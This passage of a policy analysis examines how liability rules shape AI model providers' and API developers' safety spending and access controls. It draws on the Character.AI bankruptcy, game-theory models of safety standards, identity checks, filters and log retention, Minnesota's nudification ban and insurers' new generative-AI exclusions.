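Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, is an example of a company with limited means. It filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. In early December a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026).

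A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid before people who were injured. Suppose the company had $32 million to pay creditors who were owed $50 million and all ranked equally. Each would receive 64 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the bankruptcy, so a family with a $1 million award would get $640,000. If secured lenders came first, the family could get much less.

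Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in 2024 to license its technology, but the company's assets were between $50 million and $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026), an automated news summary. A start-up's value when it launches a product is therefore a poor guide to what a victim can collect later.

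Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs, and it had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases nine months earlier, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that lawsuits ruin AI companies. Character.AI also wasn't a typical API customer, because it had developed its own technology. But its finances help explain why Megan Garcia's lawyers worked to keep Google in the case, and anyone with a new claim would also want a second defendant.

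Model providers can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. A provider worth $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has the same problem as the developer with $100,000. Ramakrishnan cites a proposal by Gabriel Weil to combine strict liability for advanced AI with punitive damages. Larger awards in cases that a provider can afford could restore some of its incentive to prevent harms that would exceed its assets.

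### When only the developer has to meet a safety standard

Lawmakers can also set safety standards in advance, and a standard for one company may change what another does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study a minimum standard for the model provider, the downstream developer or both. They find that a weak standard for the developer alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all.

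In the simplest version of the game, the provider first brings the model to some level of safety. The developer then makes it safer or leaves it as it is. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each additional unit of safety costs more than the one before. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

If they share the revenue equally and their costs are the same, their profits in the game's abstract units are:

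provider's profit = ½ × final safety − (provider's safety level)²

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

With no standard, each company contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. If the provider cut its contribution to zero, the developer would still add only 0.25, and the provider's profit would fall to 0.125.

Now the regulator requires the developer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The requirement lowers final safety to 0.49, because the provider now knows that if it contributes nothing, the developer must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The developer stays because it would still make a tiny profit, and the provider earns 0.245 without spending anything on safety.

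| Standard | Provider's safety level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the developer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the developer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the developer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider gains nothing by cutting back and the standard has no effect. A standard of 0.60 improves safety, but the developer does nearly all the safety work and makes no profit.

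With suitable standards for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. Even without the standards, each would like the other to invest more, but neither could trust a promise to do so. The developer moves last, so it would be tempted to cut its contribution after the provider had paid for its own, and the standards remove that temptation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the developer backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share and costs rise with the square of the safety added. In a later version, the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Some weak standard still backfires if both companies would have invested in performance and safety without regulation, within certain limits on how much improving one makes the other more expensive. They also simulated 49,686 games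 to test whether letting the companies renegotiate their shares would prevent this, and weak standards still backfired in some cases. A standard that applies only to the provider doesn't have this effect.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their quality controls. He thinks lawmakers need to know what each company should contribute and how it will respond to a rule for the other, rather than which single actor is best placed to prevent harm. This is a fair objection to LawAI's advice, because a single actor was enough in the filter example only because the developer's check was so expensive.

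The result probably shouldn't be applied directly to API misuse, because the game has no victims, courts or bankruptcies. It mostly concerns one provider and one developer, and it assumes that customers reward safety. That assumption fits a company selling a chatbot to hospitals much better than one selling an app that makes fake nude images of people. In the game, the developer can also make up for any safety work the provider leaves out, but a developer that uses an API can't retrain the underlying model or clean its training data. Laufer writes that the game doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

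Liability may also affect the provider differently than a standard does. In the game, the provider invests less in safety because it can count on the developer to reach a fixed level. It can't count on that from a developer that is liable but has little money. A provider that faces no liability may still invest too little, but only because someone else bears the harm.

### Does competition change the result?

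In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a similar game with several competing developers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each developer separately. The developers invest in safety too and compete for customers. A developer spends less on safety when the provider spends more, but never by enough to reduce total safety. A minimum standard for developers leaves total safety the same or increases it, although a very strict one might make them give up on the technology.

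Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost assumption, and partly to the fact that they don't model competition and fee negotiations directly. Neither game has been tested against real companies' spending, so it would be rash to choose between them. Both suggest that an unregulated provider may invest less than is best for the industry as a whole.

In Tsoy's game, this happens because the provider doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. If ten of the developers with $100,000 each use the same model, one $10,000 filter would save each of them $3,000, or $30,000 altogether. They should be willing to pay for it as a group, but each would rather let the others pay. The provider can recover some of the money through its fees, but how much depends on its bargaining power.

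In the game, a provider also invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges per token, as many API providers do. A per-token fee raises the developer's cost for each sale, so the developer sells less and the provider earns less from making the model safer than it would under a subscription.

Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves some of the developers' existing liability to the provider, safety and profits stay the same and only the access fees rise, because the provider passes the cost on. This follows the same logic as the solvent developer's purchase of the filter, and it likewise depends on the companies in the game being able to negotiate and pay everything they owe. If the developers can't pay, making the provider liable adds a cost that no company was bearing before.

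New liability gives companies more to gain from safety, but it also makes the technology less profitable, which reduces what they are willing to invest. The first effect is stronger if precautions can prevent most of the harm. Tsoy's analysis covers only fairly minor errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, so it offers little guidance on catastrophes.

### Strict liability or negligence?

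The provider in the filter example was strictly liable, but a negligence rule can also give it reason to install the filter. If a court regards the filter as reasonable care, a provider that installs it spends $10,000 and owes nothing for the harm that still gets through. A provider that doesn't install it expects to pay $40,000. The remaining $10,000 of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence, rather than on the provider as it does under strict liability.

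Supporters of strict liability can argue that the choice of rule affects which customers a provider accepts. Suppose an app brings the provider $15,000 a year and has no value to anyone else. Even with the filter, the app costs society $20,000 a year, so it would be better if nobody ran it. Under strict liability, the provider would lose $5,000 by serving the app, so it would refuse. Under negligence, it would pay only the $10,000 for the filter, make $5,000 and keep the customer.

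Judges also need less information under strict liability. To decide a negligence case well, a court has to know which precautions were available and what they cost. A strictly liable provider weighs precautions against their cost itself, and has a reason to look for ones that no court or victim's lawyer has thought of.

The main argument for negligence is Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that the provider can't charge for. Suppose the app translates medical leaflets. It again brings the provider $15,000, but it is also worth $30,000 to patients and others who pay nothing. The total benefit is $45,000 and the total cost is still $20,000, so the app is worth having. A strictly liable provider would lose $5,000 on it and might refuse to serve it, whereas a provider liable only for negligence would keep serving it.

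These two apps are a reason to apply strict liability only to outputs such as fake nudes and negligence to general tools, although lawyers would then argue about which rule covers a new feature.

Both rules may discourage providers from studying their own models. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits could stop companies from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. Suppose an internal test finds that a filter misses one in five disguised requests. A victim's lawyer could use the result to prove that the provider knew about the weakness and was careless. The result would be less damaging under strict liability, because the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but it could still help her prove that the model caused the harm.

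For this reason Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some ways "perverse". He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that companies are investigating and reducing risks. Such checks would also help with disasters too large for any provider to pay for.

### How little anyone has measured

This analysis is theoretical, and the filter example used two invented prices to determine whether the provider or the developer could prevent harm more cheaply. Real providers rarely publish what a filter costs, how many sales they lose by using it or how much misuse it prevents. Without those figures, nobody can say with confidence which company can prevent a given kind of misuse more cheaply.

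There is also no good evidence of how liability changes a model provider's spending on safety. Laufer and colleagues turned to game theory partly because they considered it "prohibitive" to assess each type of regulation empirically. They cite a 1993 analysis by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which showed that product liability doesn't necessarily hamper innovation, but it concerned a single firm, not a chain of companies that could pass costs to one another.

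The new laws have had little time to produce evidence. Minnesota's nudification ban was in force for two months before an appeals court suspended it, and the EU's ban took effect only this month. xAI switched off a feature in Minnesota, but one company's response to one law doesn't show whether it spent more on safety or just withdrew the product. A useful study would compare providers' safeguards before and after a change in the law, using the same misuse tests each time. It would also need a group of providers the law didn't affect, which may be hard to find because most large providers sell the same models worldwide.

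## How do liability rules affect who gets API access and on what terms?

A model provider that fears liability can spend more on safety, but it can also change whom it sells access to and on what terms. Honest developers and their users may then face extra checks, less privacy or outright refusal.

### How the controls work

OpenAI may verify a developer's identity before giving access to certain models or features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the developer may have to show an original government ID from a supported country, sometimes with a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. A business may have to supply official records and describe its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. These checks make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. But the maker of the photo app could still pass by submitting genuine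 documents and lying about what it was building.

A developer can attach a code to each request so that the provider can tell end users apart, which identity checks on the developer don't help with. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends a "safety identifier", made by scrambling the user's email address or account name so that OpenAI can't read it. If OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that identifier without blocking the developer's other users.

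Sending these codes is optional, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the developer. Resellers encourage developers to send them too, and OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that without the codes, one user's violation can get a developer's whole account blocked. The codes suit a large retailer with a few abusive customers, but they wouldn't stop the photo app, because its maker could invent a new code for every request, and blocking one pupil would leave the app running.

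Filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk and may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If a developer's account repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the account's access to the model. OpenAI currently names only suspicious activity in biology or chemistry as grounds for blocking an individual identifier. A filter on finished pictures would be the best control against the photo app because it doesn't rely on the developer's honesty.

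Keeping logs lets the provider look for patterns across many requests. For its most capable models, Anthropic normally keeps logs for 30 days, but CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that the company can keep material flagged by its safety software for up to two years.

A provider can also vary safeguards by customer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but its safeguards could block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only to the US government, selected security partners and approved biology researchers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes programmes in which security and life-science customers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

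Finally, a provider can refuse to serve some regions. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API, and may suspend anyone who uses or offers access to the API elsewhere. Regional blocking is less precise through an API than in a consumer app, because requests normally come from the developer's server, not the end user's phone. If one US state banned a feature, an API provider would have to either rely on developers to find out where their users were or switch the feature off more widely.

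### Changes that followed new laws and lawsuits

Minnesota's nudification ban is the clearest evidence that liability can change a product. According to Ticong, xAI said it had disabled Grok's nudification capability for users in the state and added local restrictions to its image generator, Grok Imagine. It also reported an increase of more than 10% in its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota. xAI's rules already prohibited users from nudifying real people, but the company made these changes only when it faced the state's penalties.

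Because the changes applied to one state and followed the law so closely, another explanation is unlikely. Their effect on victims is harder to judge. If xAI went from blocking 1,000 prompts a day to blocking 1,100, the extra 100 might be requests for fake nudes, harmless swimwear pictures or both. The reported changes also concern people who use Grok directly, so they don't show how xAI treats developers who buy API access.

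The two sides disagreed about what the changes cost. In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited an xAI declaration that the company could switch off the image-editing feature selectively, and argued that any financial harm was minor. xAI said it could lose money and users if it changed Grok, but the judge found that it hadn't shown it was likely to lose them soon. If xAI restored the feature in Minnesota after the appeals court suspended the law in October, that would be further evidence that the law had kept it off.

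Lawsuits may have had a similar effect at Character.AI. In November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. But regulators and parents were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. This example also involves a consumer app, not an API.

### What SpaceX has set aside

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, records $530 million for litigation losses that the company considered probable and could estimate as of 31 December 2025. After listing lawsuits over Grok's images, Minnesota's lawyers told the court that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had set aside this money for "these and other claims", so the full sum would overstate what the images alone have cost the company.

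SpaceX doesn't break this sum down. The lawsuits it describes over Grok's images began in January 2026, and it was also fighting older cases, including a patent verdict against Twitter that came to $172 million with interest and a €120 million EU fine over the social network X.

By August the amount set aside had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes a mixture of privacy, deepfake and patent disputes. SpaceX might have paid or settled other disputes, so the fall doesn't show that the Grok cases had become less serious.

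Even the full $530 million would be about 4% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI business spent on equipment and other capital projects in 2025. The company may worry more about losing customers or markets. It warned investors that new laws could force it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue certain features", and that it had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory sanctions. Companies list many risks in filings for investors, so the warning isn't evidence that SpaceX plans to restrict its API.

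### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have begun to change their terms as well. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers, which can add them to ordinary business liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes what each removes:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that can include libel and invasion of privacy.
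- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

The exclusions define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. That definition would cover almost any app built on a foundation model.

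Suppose a customer uses a retailer's photo editor to make a fake nude, and the victim sues the retailer for invasion of privacy. Under an older policy that doesn't mention AI, the insurer might have to pay. With either of the first two exclusions, the retailer would probably have to pay the claim itself, unless it had bought separate cover. Its promise to indemnify the model provider would also be worth less, because no insurer would fund it. Providers might therefore start asking developers for proof of AI insurance before granting access to riskier models, which would be hardest on small firms.

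Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI risks for an extra premium. The law firm Fenwick likewise sees insurers moving from covering AI risks implicitly to either covering them explicitly or, more often, excluding them.

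The insurers are responding to lawsuits of many kinds. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits increased nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, but patent and copyright claims made up almost a quarter of them. The exclusions therefore show that insurers are worried about AI claims in general, not that API misuse in particular has become expensive.

### Restrictions with other causes

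Several of the best-known limits on access have little obvious connection with liability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). Anthropic wanted those organisations to secure their software before attackers had similar tools.

OpenAI introduced its identity checks in April 2025, a month before the ruling in *Garcia*. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. It had also announced it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it suspected of using its technology for surveillance and influence operations. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever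 they were based, arguing that Chinese law could force them to help the country's intelligence services.

Providers may have liability in mind when they restrict API access, even if their public explanations don't mention it. But they clearly have other reasons to control access, including security, their reputation and government policy, so an increase in identity checks after a new liability law wouldn't by itself show that the law had caused it.

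### Privacy and the customers who object

A provider that keeps logs to catch misuse also keeps the business secrets and personal information in them. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule, Microsoft restricted employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to CX Today.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after businesses complained. Under the new system, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage and set their own retention policies, but Anthropic's software still monitors the data for misuse, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company will phase in the system from autumn 2026.

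The new arrangement protects confidential data better, but it may make it harder for victims to get evidence. If someone misuses a customer's app, the victim may have to get the records from that customer, which decides how long to keep them and may be the company she is suing. A liability rule that rewarded providers for keeping evidence would encourage them to keep these records themselves, against the wishes of some of their largest customers.

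### Small and foreign developers

Identity checks can exclude honest developers. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who failed verification over a document-language mismatch complains about lacking access to certain advanced models. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer working alone describes being rejected with no chance to retry. OpenAI says it can't manually override the results, although rejected developers keep their existing access. Two complaints are too few to show how often honest developers are rejected.

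Greater liability could make a provider less willing to take small customers. Suppose it earns $200 a year in profit from each of 10,000 small developers, before any costs of misuse. Ten of them build abusive apps that cause $500,000 of harm each. If the provider has to pay for all of that harm, it owes $5 million, or $500 per developer, and loses an average of $300 on each one.

Now suppose a $50 check on each developer would stop eight of the ten abusive ones. The provider's liability would fall to $100 per account, leaving a profit of $50 per account, so it would keep serving small developers. But if the check cost $150, the provider would lose $50 per account and would have to raise its prices or stop serving small customers. The revenue from a large customer that pays thousands of dollars a month would easily cover either check.

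The check may also reject honest developers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of them, it would block about 200 while stopping eight abusive ones. Foreign developers could be overrepresented among those 200 if the software read their documents poorly.

### Moving to open-weight models

Some developers that lose API access will switch to models with downloadable weights, since misuse such as making fake nudes doesn't require the most capable model. The app in *Doe v. xAI* allegedly relied on Stability AI's open-weight models. This doesn't show that its maker chose them because of API controls, and no one has reliably measured how many developers switch for that reason.

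In the example above, suppose six of the eight developers that the check stops move to open-weight models and cause just as much harm. Victims' losses then fall by only $1 million, although the provider's liability still falls by $4 million. The provider therefore has reason to spend more on checks than they are worth to society. At $150 per account, for instance, the checks would cost $1.5 million and prevent $1 million of harm.

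Switching also burdens the abuser, who must find a suitable model and run it. A company that hosts the model can still intervene, but nobody has that control over someone who runs it on their own computer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, suggests that hosts enforce rules against models tailored to make intimate images without consent.

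Supporters of liability can reply that victims may also sue open-weight developers, as the case against Stability AI shows. If courts hold such companies responsible for careless releases, the companies will have more reason to clean their training data and test their models before release, and abusive developers will find fewer unsafe models to switch to.

That reply is stronger for future models than for existing ones, since a court can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Some publishers are hobbyists with little money or foreign companies outside its jurisdiction. And if liability persuaded careful companies to stop publishing weights, researchers and small firms would lose useful models while the careless publishers remained. So suing open-weight developers would reduce displacement but probably not end it.

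### What each legal system should encourage

The second column of this table contains predictions, based on the incentives each legal system creates. There is little evidence yet to test them.

| Legal system | Access policy it should encourage | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US tort law with uncertain immunity | Open sign-up for most models, standard filters on images, and quick action on complaints | Weak: Character.AI restricted minors' use after lawsuits, but it faced other pressure too |
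| US liability shield | Open sign-up with fewer checks, except for the most dangerous capabilities | None, because Congress hasn't enacted the shield the White House wants |
| China's content-producer rule | Sales mainly to identified businesses with registered apps, broad filters, and fast suspension | The rules already steer public apps towards approved models, but their effect on API contracts is unclear |
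| EU duties with product liability | Strong filters by default, limits on fine-tuning, and fewer features in Europe | Too early: the nudification ban began on 2 December, and the new product rules apply from 9 December |

In the United States, a provider has reason to match its competitors' filters and to close an account when victims complain. It has less reason to search for abusive customers, since whatever it finds could be used against it. A strict state law like Minnesota's would change these incentives. Because an API provider often can't tell which state an end user is in, it might switch off a risky feature for the whole country.

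Shielding providers from liability would remove much of their financial reason to check customers, but OpenAI's identity checks and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos suggest that providers would still limit access for their own reasons. Developers would face more of the lawsuits alone, so insurers' exclusions would hurt them more. Those with enough bargaining power might demand better filters from the provider.

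Losing one small customer would hurt a Chinese provider far less than having its whole service suspended, so it has reason to refuse developers it has doubts about and to block some lawful material to be safe. Foreign developers may find it especially hard to show that their apps comply with Chinese rules.

In the EU, the risk of a fine under the nudification ban should lead a provider to filter images by default rather than leave that choice to the developer. Product liability should make it cautious about offering fine-tuning, since it may be liable for the changes it allows. The provider should also forbid high-risk uses such as hiring unless the customer has a separate agreement, even if some honest developers go to other suppliers as a result.
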